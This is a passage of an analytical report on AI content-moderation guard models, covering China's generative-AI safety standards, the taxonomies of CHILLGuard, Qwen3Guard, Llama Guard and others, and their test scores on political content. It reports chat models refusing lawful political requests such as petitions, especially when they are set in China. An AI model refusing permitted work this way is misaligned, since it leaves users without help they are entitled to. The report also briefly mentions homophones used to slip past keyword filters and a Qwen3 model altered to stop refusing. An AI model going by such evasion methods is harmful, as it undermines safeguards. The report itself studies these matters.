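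These groups closely follow the five items in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Some of the 2019 prohibitions no longer have their own entry. Insults to heroes and martyrs, for example, now presumably count as harm to the national image or as other illegal content.

GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), made the checklist a national standard and kept its 31 risks.

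### Keyword lists and classifiers

GB/T 45654 names filtering techniques in its main text, which neither the 2019 provisions nor the Interim Measures do. Providers must filter all training data before using it, by methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. They must also use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect illegal or unhealthy messages from users, and suspend service to people who keep sending them. TC260-003 had set the limit at three such messages in a row or five in a day, but the newer standard lets each provider choose and announce its own. If a model runs on the user's device, the provider must also have the model's output checked there, with tools such as keyword libraries.

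An appendix specifies that a provider's keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the provider can choose how to allocate the other 7,500. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks, but keywords need not cover the remaining 14, perhaps because few words reliably indicate a breach of business ethics.

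This covers more than most guard models try to detect. A guard can often recognise a threat or an ethnic slur from the text alone, but it would need medical knowledge to judge whether medical information is grossly inaccurate. It may also be unable to tell whether a document contains someone's trade secrets.

Whether a provider meets some of the standard's pass marks also depends on how often its classifier makes mistakes. A provider must check at least 10% of its training data with tools such as keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must come out clean. Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 4% on Meta's English test of responses. A classifier with that rate would flag about 4% of clean data, so the data would fail.

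A provider can easily avoid this problem by using one classifier for both jobs. Once the provider has removed everything the classifier flags, the same classifier will find almost nothing wrong in the test, however much it missed the first time. The standard's manual check is therefore important. For each type of data, such as text or images, people must examine at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be clean.

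The standard requires at least 90% of the chatbot's answers to be free of all 31 risks, in a test of at least 1,000 questions. The test covers what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so a company can't make an unsafe chatbot pass by using a guard to block its bad answers. The company can use the guard to grade the answers or to train the chatbot to write better ones.

The standard also sets refusal rates. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions designed to draw out content in the first two groups, but may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which has to include questions about China's system, beliefs, history, and heroes and martyrs. A chatbot therefore has to discuss many political topics while keeping its answers within the rules, which would be difficult with a guard that blocked any mention of politics.

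### What is in force in December 2026

The 2019 provisions have been in force since March 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and the authorities still apply them. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in its latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing procedure by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which call an already filed model, had completed a simpler registration.

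GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China lists it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not automatically illegal. But it probably has more influence than a mere recommendation, because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing, registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion.

The duty to detect harmful messages and the 90% pass rate are in the standard's main text, while the list of 31 risks and the size of the keyword library carry less weight because they are in appendices marked "for reference". In the older standard, TC260-003, the list was a normative (binding) appendix. The newer standard covers the same topics, but it is unclear whether TC260 formally withdrew the older one.

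How closely companies follow these texts is also uncertain. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, doubts that Chinese companies will always prioritise the standards as they rush to release new models.

China's measures on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that providers must still meet their existing content moderation duties. That month, the Cyberspace Administration published another draft revision of the general rules for internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) describes a new section on AI services, with provisions on labelling AI-generated content and responding to major safety risks.

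### CHILLGuard uses the official list

CHILLGuard's five groups and 31 categories match the official list of risks in TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 one for one, in the same order, with only small differences in the English wording. When Yu and colleagues introduce the taxonomy, they credit the 2019 provisions, the Interim Measures and China's Civil Code, but mention neither standard. The match is so close that they almost certainly took the list from one of the two.

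This gives CHILLGuard a practical advantage for companies in China, because its labels correspond to the risks their classifiers should cover. The labels alone don't show whether it detects all 31 risks well enough.

The official list also fits a guard model awkwardly. The standards describe risks in training data and in a chatbot's output, whereas CHILLGuard's developers concentrated on users' prompts. Many categories apply to both prompts and output, such as separatist propaganda, which a user can request and a chatbot can write. But "unreliable content" that cannot help the user is a fault in an answer. For a prompt, the category must mean something else, perhaps a request likely to produce useless advice.

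Most of the official entries are only a short phrase, so CHILLGuard's developers also had to decide what each category covers. More than five experts with doctorates in cybersecurity, computational linguistics and legal compliance helped write the labelling rules. Another team could define the same 31 categories differently. Harming the national image, for instance, could mean anything from mocking the flag to criticising an economic policy.

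Chinese researchers do not all use the official list. ChineseSafe, the public benchmark on which CHILLGuard also did well, has four classes and ten sub-classes. Its developers wanted to follow China's rules on online content and added three types for the Chinese context: political sensitivity, pornography, and variant or homophonic words. The last is unusual because it describes how people disguise a message rather than what makes it harmful. Chinese has many homophones, which people swap to get past keyword filters. A guard with a conventional taxonomy has no label for this kind of disguise, even if it can interpret the message.

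### Six taxonomies side by side

The next table compares six guards' categories on six subjects. "Own" means the guard has at least one category for the subject or part of it. "Merged" means a category combines the subject with something else. "None" means no category names the subject, though a broad one such as illegal activity could still cover some cases. The NVIDIA column uses the 23 categories of its Nemotron guard, and the ShieldGemma column uses the four harms that the text models target.

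| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | NVIDIA Nemotron | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard | CHILLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Own: elections | None | Merged with misinformation and conspiracy | Own: politically sensitive topics | Merged into extremism | Own: subversion; national security and image; separatism |
| Public order | None | None | None | None | Own: social disruption | Merged with separatism |
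| Hate and discrimination | Own: hate | Own: hate speech; harassment | Own: identity hate; harassment | Merged into unethical acts | Merged into abuse, threats and bullying | Own: nine kinds of discrimination; ethnic hatred |
| Sexual content | Own: sexual content; sex crimes; child exploitation | Own: sexually explicit content | Own: sexual; sexual (minor) | Own: sexual content or acts | Own: illegal pornography; child abuse | Merged with violence |
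| Commercial violations | Own: intellectual property | None | Own: copyright and trademarks; fraud | Own: copyright | Own: trade secrets; economic crimes | Own: five, including unfair competition |
| Privacy | Own: privacy | None | Own: personal information | Own: personal information | Own: personal privacy | Own: privacy; personal information; use of likeness |

Although Qwen3Guard is Chinese, its nine categories are closer to Llama Guard 3's than to the Chinese standard's. Of the taxonomies compared, only CHILLGuard's has most of the standard's political and commercial categories.

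The lists differ most in how finely they divide discrimination. The Chinese standard separates it into nine kinds, including discrimination by region and by occupation, but discrimination by sexual orientation or gender identity can only go under "other". Qwen3Guard puts discrimination, hate speech, insults, defamation and extremism into a single category, "Unethical Acts", so a company could not use that label alone to block racial hatred while allowing rude jokes.

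YuFeng-XGuard divides hate speech into abusive language, defamation, threats and cyberbullying, none of which specifically covers discrimination. A politely worded argument for refusing jobs to an ethnic minority would fit poorly under all four, and would perhaps go under the separate category for violations of social ethics.

The official Chinese list is the least precise on sexual content. It combines violence, obscenity and pornography in one entry, so a developer cannot tell from CHILLGuard's label which of them it found. Llama Guard 3, the Nemotron guard and YuFeng-XGuard all have a separate entry for the sexual abuse of children, but the Chinese list does not. Developers who must report such material to the police would need another tool to find it.

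Western taxonomies mostly limit commercial violations to copyright and similar rights, while the Chinese standard also includes business ethics, trade secrets and monopolistic conduct. YuFeng-XGuard covers trade secrets but has no category for copyright, and Qwen3Guard covers copyright but not trade secrets.

Some Western categories have no entry of their own in the Chinese standard, TC260-003. Llama Guard 3 has categories for suicide and self-harm and for weapons of mass destruction, and the Nemotron guard has one for malware. In the Chinese standard, self-harm presumably falls under harm to health, and malware under other illegal content. The standard also mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons as longer-term risks that providers should watch, but outside its list of 31 risks. A guard built around that list therefore cannot report these harms separately.

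### How each guard words its political category

Llama Guard 3 has the narrowest political category. It covers false information about elections, such as the wrong date or place for voting. Messages that insult a president, praise a dictatorship or demand a revolution fall outside it, although a call for violence would fit another category. ShieldGemma has no political category.

NVIDIA's heading "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" does not make clear whether the category covers all political content or only misleading political content. The other two terms suggest the latter, but if it covers all political content, a campaign speech could count. The Nemotron list also has a category for high-risk government decision-making, which seems to concern how officials use AI rather than what people say about politics.

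Qwen3Guard's heading, "Politically Sensitive Topics", is also broader than its definition. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines the category as deliberately inventing or spreading false information about government actions, history or public figures. The information must be "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or causing social harm. An accurate account of a government crackdown does not meet this definition, however sensitive the topic, and neither does an opinion, since nobody can prove it false.

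Two other parts of Alibaba's policy could make the category wider in practice. First, the policy targets harmful information or advice in chatbot answers, but in prompts it also targets questions that "raise potentially harmful topics". A user who asks what happened at a protest has raised a politically sensitive topic without spreading any false information. Second, the template leaves out the definition, so the published wording affects verdicts only through training.

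YuFeng-XGuard has no political heading. Its taxonomy comes from S-Eval, a safety benchmark by researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026) explains that the team wanted an established, open taxonomy instead of a new one of its own, which could introduce its own biases. It has nine broad areas of risk and 28 categories, and two categories under "Extremism" have political content:

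- "Social Disruption" covers incitement to riots, "illegal assemblies" and other activities intended to severely disrupt public order.
- "Extremist Ideological Trends" covers radical ideologies that advocate violence, hatred or "the overthrow of established systems".

Whether a text incites an illegal assembly depends on local law. If the police have refused permission for a march, a leaflet inviting people to join it might count as incitement, even if the organisers plan a peaceful event. The same leaflet would be lawful in a country where marches need no permission. Llama Guard 3 has no obvious category for this kind of incitement.

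The second category does not require violence. Its definition joins violence, hatred and overthrow with "or", so a peaceful call to replace a monarchy or a one-party state could qualify if a model classified the ideology as radical. The wording resembles the Chinese standard's entry on overthrowing the socialist system, with "established systems" in place of "the socialist system". It could be a generalised version of the Chinese rule or an ordinary, loosely written description of extremism. Most of the other 26 categories, such as drugs, malware and medical advice, would look normal in a Western classifier.

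CHILLGuard has the most direct political categories. They cover incitement to subvert the state, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. None of them requires the content to be false. A true report of official corruption could harm the national image, and a factually accurate argument for Taiwan's independence could count as separatism. The standard has a separate entry for false and harmful information, which is the closest to Qwen3Guard's definition.

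### Two readings of Alibaba's wording

The gap between Qwen3Guard's political heading and its definition has at least two possible explanations. Alibaba may have started from a Chinese moderation policy and rewritten it for foreign users but kept a familiar heading. Or it may have written an ordinary rule against political misinformation and given it a misleading name.

Qwen3Guard's policy may have been adapted for export. "Politically sensitive" is a common expression in Chinese content moderation, and ChineseSafe uses a very similar term for one of its types of illegal content. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654, so it knew the official list well, but Qwen3Guard leaves out socialist values, subversion, separatism and the national image. The technical report describes the guard as suitable for "global LLM deployments", and foreign customers would have little use for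 those categories.

The main evidence that the category is an ordinary misinformation rule is its definition. It requires a false statement, intent and a risk of harm, which would make little sense in a rule meant to suppress criticism of the government. Llama Guard 3's elections category also depends on falsehood, and NVIDIA puts politics and misinformation under one heading. Alibaba states that its categories should cover widely recognised social and ethical concerns, which plausibly describes the other eight.

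But Qwen3Guard's misinformation rule seems political rather than general. It covers false claims about governments, history and public figures, while no category specifically covers false claims about vaccines or investments. "Unethical Acts" mentions misinformation only in connection with ethics. Alibaba may have considered political falsehoods more dangerous, or it may have set out to restrict political content and then limited the rule to false claims.

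The requirement that a statement be "demonstrably untrue" also leaves open who decides what is true. Most sources would agree on the number of votes in an election, but a government's account of how many people died in a famine or a military crackdown can differ greatly from the one foreign historians accept. The same definition could therefore lead to different labels in Beijing and in Paris.

The two explanations are compatible, since a Chinese company that wanted to make a political category acceptable abroad could easily have turned it into a rule about misinformation. The published wording fits that account slightly better than it fits a rule with no Chinese background, mainly because of the heading and the lack of a wider misinformation category. This is weak evidence about Alibaba's intentions, and no known statement by the company explains the choice.

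Alibaba may have better evidence, because the Qwen team divided its policy into a finer taxonomy and collected sample prompts for each part before generating training prompts. If the political part included topics such as Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the case that the category exports Chinese rules would be much stronger, whereas a list of only fake government announcements and invented quotations would suggest an ordinary misinformation rule. Without that list, the guard's verdicts on political messages are a better guide to what the category covers than its definitions.

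### Supporting Chinese without adopting Chinese rules

NVIDIA's CultureGuard project (2025) shows that a guard can learn Chinese without learning Chinese regulation. It started from NVIDIA's English safety dataset and produced versions in Chinese, Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The method has four steps:

1. A language model separates the examples that depend on a particular culture from those that would make sense anywhere.
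2. It rewrites the culture-specific examples for each target language, so that they refer to suitable people, places and customs.
3. A translation system translates the examples.
4. Automatic checks remove poor results.

If an English example contains an insult about an American ethnic minority, a direct translation might describe a prejudice that few people in China would recognise. An adapted version could refer to a group that faces similar insults in China, which would give the guard a better chance of detecting such abuse from Chinese users.

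The whole dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. NVIDIA used it to train the Nemotron guard in the table above. The adaptation changes the language and cultural references but keeps NVIDIA's harm categories. The Chinese examples therefore have no label for subverting state power or harming the national image, so training on them shouldn't teach the guard those rules. A message in Chinese calling for the country to hold multi-party elections would not clearly violate NVIDIA's policy, except perhaps under the ambiguous political heading.

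NVIDIA thus uses "culture" more narrowly than Yu and colleagues, who developed CHILLGuard. For NVIDIA, adapting to a culture means recognising the same harms in local forms. Yu and colleagues also want a guard to understand Chinese wordplay and allusions, but for them adapting to the culture includes adapting to China's regulations.

CHILLGuard kept much of the text of the Chinese examples it took from PolyGuard but relabelled them under a different policy. NVIDIA's CultureGuard changed the language of existing data and kept the original policy. A developer who wanted a guard for a registered chatbot in China could not rely on CultureGuard's kind of adaptation alone, because it would not provide labels based on Chinese rules.

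Qwen3Guard is a similar case from a Chinese company. Its training data has more Chinese than any other language, yet its taxonomy leaves out most of the official political risks. A provider in China that used it as its only classifier would not meet the standard's recommendation to cover all 31 risks. It would need to add keywords, a second classifier or more training, as it would with a guard from NVIDIA.

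## How guard models perform under another political setting's rules

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests how guard models classify Chinese political content. It uses PolST, an in-house dataset on politically sensitive topics. PolST has 1,412 prompts, 862 of which Alibaba counts as harmful, and 4,038 responses, half of which it counts as harmful. Alibaba ran Qwen3Guard and guards from five American developers on the dataset. The table shows each guard's F1 score on PolST and, for comparison, on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest, a general test of harmful prompts. NVIDIA's entry is the predecessor of its multilingual Nemotron guard.

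| Guard | PolST prompts | PolST responses | WildGuardTest prompts in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.8 | 28.0 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 18.9 | 22.9 | 65.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 17.8 | 17.7 | 82.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 13.0 | 17.5 | 49.2 |
| NVIDIA 8B | 5.7 | 26.3 | 60.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 48.3 | 46.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 88.6 | 90.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 72.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |

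Llama Guard 3's score of 19.8 means that it missed almost nine in ten of the prompts that Alibaba counts as harmful. Alibaba's table gives only F1, but anyone can work out the recall for a given precision:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

A guard that flagged prompts at random would have a precision of about 61%, because 61% of the prompts are harmful. At that precision, Llama Guard 3's recall would be 0.198 × 0.61 / (1.22 − 0.198), or 11.8%. If all its flags were correct, its recall would be 11.0%. Either way, it caught about 100 of the 862 harmful prompts. The same calculation gives a recall of about 7% for ShieldGemma, 3% for NVIDIA's guard and between 32% and 40% for PolyGuard-Qwen.

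A program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 75.8, with 100% recall and 61% precision. That is higher than the score of any of the American guards or of Qwen3Guard in loose mode, yet the program would be useless as a filter. F1 is therefore a poor measure of false alarms on a test with this many harmful prompts.

The Chinese language explains only a small part of the low scores. On WildGuardTest, a general test, Llama Guard 3 drops about 6 points, from 76.4 in English to 70.3 in Chinese. It scores another 50 points lower on PolST, the political test. WildGuard, PolyGuard-Qwen and NVIDIA's guard also score far higher on the translated WildGuardTest than on PolST.

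PolyGuard-Qwen leads the American guards on Chinese political content. It may have inherited some Chinese political judgements from its Qwen base model, but its Chinese safety data could also explain the result, since it leads the American guards on the general Chinese test too. Alibaba did not test the version of PolyGuard built on a French base model, so the table does not show how much each factor contributed.

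Most of Qwen3Guard's apparent advantage in Alibaba's headline results for Chinese prompts comes from PolST, a test that Alibaba labelled itself. Averaged across three sets of Chinese prompts, using the better mode for each test, Qwen3Guard-8B leads PolyGuard-Qwen by 16.7 points (85.1 to 68.4). Without PolST, the lead is 4.9 points.

### What the strict and loose scores suggest

Qwen3Guard's results suggest that whether many of the prompts in PolST count as harmful is a matter of policy. Its two modes differ only on prompts that the guard labels "controversial", so their F1 scores put bounds on how many harmful prompts it gave that label.

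The guard must have labelled between 23% and 43% of the 862 harmful prompts "controversial". The low figure assumes that strict mode raised no false alarms. In that case, it caught about 686 harmful prompts and loose mode caught 488, so the 198 that only strict mode caught were "controversial". The high figure assumes that strict mode caught all 862 and raised about 222 false alarms. Loose mode would then have caught between 488 and 614, depending on how many of those false alarms it shared, and catching only 488 would leave 374 "controversial".

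PolST therefore labels as harmful many prompts that Alibaba's own guard classifies as open to disagreement. This would make sense if Alibaba's annotators labelled prompts partly by topic. A question about a banned protest is on a sensitive topic but rarely contains the "demonstrably untrue" claim that Alibaba's definition of the political category requires.

The gap between modes is 5 points on PolST responses and 16 on prompts. This is consistent with the guard labelling prompts by topic, because an answer can assert a falsehood outright. It isn't proof, because the modes also differ less on responses than on prompts in other tests. The guard may also use the controversial label when a prompt is unclear.

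Alibaba does not appear to have released the PolST prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 862 harmful ones involve falsehoods and how many involve merely unwelcome topics. Alibaba links to a public copy of its test of reasoning traces, but it calls PolST "in-house" and gives only the dataset's subject and size.

A Chinese developer's political category can include much more than falsehoods. *SingGuard* (2026) lists political rumours alongside advocacy of fundamental political change, illegal protests, "distortion" of sensitive history and insults to leaders. If PolST resembles that list, a Western guard could score poorly on it while working as its developers intended. If PolST consists mostly of invented government announcements, the low scores would be more worrying, though most Western taxonomies have no category for such announcements either.

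Other Chinese developers have been more open with their test data. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 37,660 Chinese prompts and responses labeled "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed". They kept the underlying safety policy private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the labels from the rules but can see from the examples what the researchers count as harmful. One published principle is that a faithful translation of harmful text is itself unsafe. A guard whose developers allow such translations would lose points on these cases, and a reader of the data could see why.

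### Retraining Llama Guard in Taiwan

In a test in Taiwan, Llama Guard failed in a different way, by missing content that its own categories cover. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guard for Taiwanese users that researchers at Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom released in April 2026. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 local prompts and kept its harm categories.

The data came from two public collections, one of about 25,000 conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and one of about 75,000 posts from the gossip board of PTT, a large Taiwanese online forum. The researchers used the titles of the PTT posts as prompts. They scored all the prompts with Google's and OpenAI's moderation services and selected 2,939 for human annotation. At least two people labelled each one and discussed any disagreements.

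This produced only 669 harmful prompts, 621 of them from PTT. To get more, the team had a language model write three harmful variations of each of 882 harmless chatbot prompts. The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that another developer had modified to stop it refusing. People checked the variations and kept 633. The final pool had 18,134 prompts, about 7% of them harmful, close to the share in ToxicChat's real conversations.

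The researchers tested the guards on 665 other prompts from the pool, 133 harmful and 532 safe. Llama Guard 3 caught 75 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 safe ones. TWGuard, the fine-tuned version, caught 125 and wrongly flagged one, raising F1 from 0.676 to 0.965.

About 69% of the 58 harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed were rhetorical questions in a style common on Taiwanese forums. The writer appears to ask for gossip but uses the question to insult someone or make a hostile point. One prompt asked how many years it would take for homosexuals to die out now that they could marry. Another asked how to have sex with girls, using a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien expression written in Chinese characters chosen for their sound. Llama Guard has categories for hate and sexual content, so these misses are mainly failures of detection.

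A small amount of local data fixed most of these problems. In a separate experiment, the team trained Llama Guard on 1,078 prompts, half of them harmful and none written by a model. Its recall rose from 56% to 98%, and its F1 reached 0.956. The Taiwanese training evidently did not weaken Llama Guard's general ability, since the full TWGuard scored higher than the original on ToxicChat, an English test, with an F1 of 0.645 compared with 0.538.

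### Qwen3Guard's false alarms in Taiwan

Qwen3Guard came closest to TWGuard's F1 in the Taiwanese test, but in strict mode it wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked the chatbot to play Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, and give a neutral speech on the Russia-Ukraine war that discussed the consequences for the Taiwan Strait and proposed a diplomatic strategy for Taiwan. Chu and colleagues consider this ordinary civic discussion.

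The speech request neither contains nor asks for a false claim, so it does not fit Alibaba's published definition of harmful political content. It could fit the broader rule against prompts that raise potentially harmful topics. The Chinese government does not recognise Taiwan as a state or its leader as a president, so a Chinese developer has an obvious reason to treat the request as sensitive. The guard might also have reacted to the impersonation of a real politician.

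Strict mode had about three times the false positive rate of loose mode, which suggests around 14 of the 21 prompts were labeled "controversial". A Taiwanese company could avoid most of these false alarms by choosing loose mode, but it would also miss more of the harmful prompts.

The test's labels also made strict mode look worse. The annotators were supposed to mark a prompt harmful only if the system should block it outright. They marked sensitive but debatable prompts as safe, leaving the chatbot to handle them. Strict mode treats debatable prompts as harmful, so it was bound to disagree with the annotators on some of them.

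These results come from one small test drawn from the same pool as TWGuard's training data, and many of the harmful examples were forum posts in a single style. Some test prompts may also closely resemble training prompts, because the language model wrote several variations of each seed. TWGuard would probably do worse on messages from another website. Chu and colleagues say they did not test it on a separate Taiwanese dataset because they lacked suitable data.

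Most of the safe prompts came from those that the Google and OpenAI services had given low scores, so the test contains few safe prompts that an American classifier would flag. This probably raises the scores of guards with policies similar to those services' and lowers Qwen3Guard's. The paper also does not give the number of safe political prompts in the test, so it is unclear whether eighteen errors are a serious problem, as they would be out of 40 prompts, or a minor one, as they would be out of 400.

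*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a Singapore government study, supports the finding that Llama Guard struggles with local language. The team tested guards on Singlish, a mix of English, Chinese, Malay and other languages. On one Singlish benchmark, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 55.2, which rose to 89.8 after the team fine-tuned it on Singaporean data. To make the comparison fairer, they mapped each guard's categories to six shared types of harm and ignored flags for anything else, such as medical advice.

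Fine-tuning can teach a guard both new expressions and new rules, so the improvement may not all come from better detection. But local text seems to have mattered most. The team's own classifier had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments alone, compared with 45.3 when trained on public English datasets.

### Western guards and political speech

Western guards also flag political opinions that people would allow. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge on English sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. All three guards classified as unsafe a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a cover to bring in foreigners for a "gargantuan voter drive". The annotators would have kept it, and one warned that removing such text would lose some political points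 of view.

The sentence about asylum was one of 54 that annotators wanted to keep because they expressed a political viewpoint. It is also hostile to immigrants, so a guard could have flagged it as hate speech. Annotators would have removed another 17 sentences for politically slanted framing. The paper does not report how often each guard flagged the sentences in either group, so it cannot show whether Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard makes more political errors, or whether either favours the left or the right.

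The guards' reasons for flagging text differed more clearly. Stranisci and colleagues examined 257,210 sentences that four older filters for toxic and sexual content had let through. Intellectual property and privacy made up 68.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. Its most common categories were non-violent crime, at 24.0% of unsafe verdicts, and "Politically Sensitive Topics", at 22.8%.

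These political flags were rare overall. Each guard flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences, so Qwen3Guard applied its political label to between 0.3% and 1% of them. The flags are still notable because Alibaba's definition requires a deliberate and demonstrable falsehood, and a classifier can seldom establish intent or falsity from a single sentence on a web page. Some of the flagged sentences may have been misinformation, though, and the annotators did not check the political flags as a group.

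The two Chinese guards, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, agreed with each other more than either did with Llama Guard. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 between the two Chinese guards, 0.30 between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, and 0.34 between MD-Judge and Llama Guard. A shared national policy probably doesn't explain this, because MD-Judge was trained on mostly Western data and GPT-4's labels. Much of the gap probably comes from Llama Guard's focus on copyright and privacy, whereas three quarters of MD-Judge's unsafe verdicts on the 257,210 sentences concerned toxicity and the representation of social groups.

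The human judgements in this study are limited. Two linguistics students in Europe labelled 500 sentences, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.46. They decided whether to remove each sentence from a model's training data, not whether a chatbot should accept it as a message. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged, partly because the guards were enforcing different rules.

### What chat models refuse

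Research on chat models offers a better way to test for political rules, and the method would also work on classifiers such as Qwen3Guard. Chat models can refuse requests without a separate guard, however, so their refusals are only indirect evidence about classifiers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten chat models in September 2026. Four came from American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other two were small open-weight models, one from each country.

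The study builds on earlier research that found Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people organise. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether chat models make the same distinction, and whether they make it only for China.

They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pensions, elections and online speech. All involved lawful and nonviolent activity. The requests varied in three ways:

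- **Place:** China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.
- **Activity:** organising other people, for instance through a petition or a strike, or working alone on a text that takes a position.
- **Position:** for or against the government's policy.

Within each set, only the names of the cities and the government changed, so if a model helped with a petition in Canada but refused the same petition in China, the difference had to come from the place. In one example, Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a practical plan for the Canadian city but refused the Chinese request and directed the user to official channels.

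The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models explicitly refused.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising others | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Setting a request in China rather than abroad raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Organising people raised it by 27 points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. The models even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support without organising anyone.

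American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China but almost none set elsewhere. Most of the refused requests involved organising against the government. The study does not establish why, but the models may have treated such activity as dangerous for a user in China or learned the pattern from text about Chinese censorship. An American model can therefore be stricter about Chinese politics without any Chinese regulator requiring it.

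### Possible explanations for the refusals

Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for the Chinese models' behaviour, including that these models are more cautious about everything. They compared refusals of 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with refusals of 58 equally severe non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the eight models' nationalities in every possible way, about 24% of the combinations gave a gap at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap disappeared.

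That comparison is inconclusive, but general caution cannot explain why the same model refuses to help with a petition in China and helps with an identical one in Canada. A reaction to place names is also an unlikely explanation, because requests set in foreign and fictional places had similar refusal rates. A tendency to refuse organising requests of any kind explains only a small part of the effect, since asking for help with organising non-political events, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by 8 points.

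The models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without involving anyone else, which is more than the theory of selective censorship predicts. The researchers tested whether this was because the models could not tell criticism from organising by asking the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three models completed the whole task and correctly classified 95.2% of the solitary criticism, so they could recognise the distinction but did not follow it when deciding what to refuse.

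Three explanations remain. Developers may block more than the law requires because they are unsure what it prohibits and a mistake could have serious consequences. Safety training on other harms may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. Or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text, some of which comes from state media. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

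In Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries was about 20 points, compared with 62 in English. The models also avoided more requests without refusing them, for instance by directing the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23% of the political responses in Chinese and 2% in English. The gap widens if these answers are counted as failures to help, but it is still smaller than in English.

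AI reviewers classified most of the answers. They agreed closely with people on a sample of 480, but their classifications of the Chinese answers were still preliminary. The study also counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so some refusals may have come from a separate filter, possibly a guard model. The researchers could not tell which ones.

No published study appears to have run these requests through Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard. The test would be easy to run because the researchers released all the English prompts. It would also avoid the main weakness of PolST, because a tester could check whether the guard's verdict changes when a request names Suzhou instead of Toronto, without having to decide whether a petition is harmful.

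### Scoring one policy against another's labels

Most guard tests do need a correct answer for each message, and that answer depends on somebody's policy. A low recall can therefore reflect poor detection, a mismatch between the guard's policy and the test's, or both. Ignoring accidental flags, the two combine in a simple way:

recall on the test = share of the test's harmful items that the guard's policy covers × share of those items that it detects

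Llama Guard 3's recall on PolST is about 11%. Its policy may cover all the harmful prompts in the test while the guard misses most of them, or the policy may cover 14% of the harmful prompts and the guard may detect 80% of those. F1 scores can't show which explanation is correct.

The Taiwanese test allows a rough estimate of how many harmful PolST prompts fall outside Llama Guard's policy. Its annotators used Llama Guard's categories, so the policy should cover nearly all the harmful prompts in that test, and Llama Guard detected 56% of them. If it detects prohibited content in PolST equally well, its policy covers only about a fifth of the 862 harmful prompts there. It would have caught about 100, missed about 75 through poor detection and let through almost 690 that its policy doesn't prohibit. The real detection rate could be quite different, since political prompts from mainland China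 differ from Taiwanese forum posts. But even if Llama Guard detected only 30% of what its policy prohibits, more than 60% of the harmful prompts would fall outside that policy.

A single false positive rate has the same problem, because it combines disagreements over rules with plain mistakes. When Qwen3Guard in strict mode flags a speech by Taiwan's president, it is wrong under the Taiwanese annotators' rules but may be right under Alibaba's. Flagging a harmless question about cooking is wrong under any rules.

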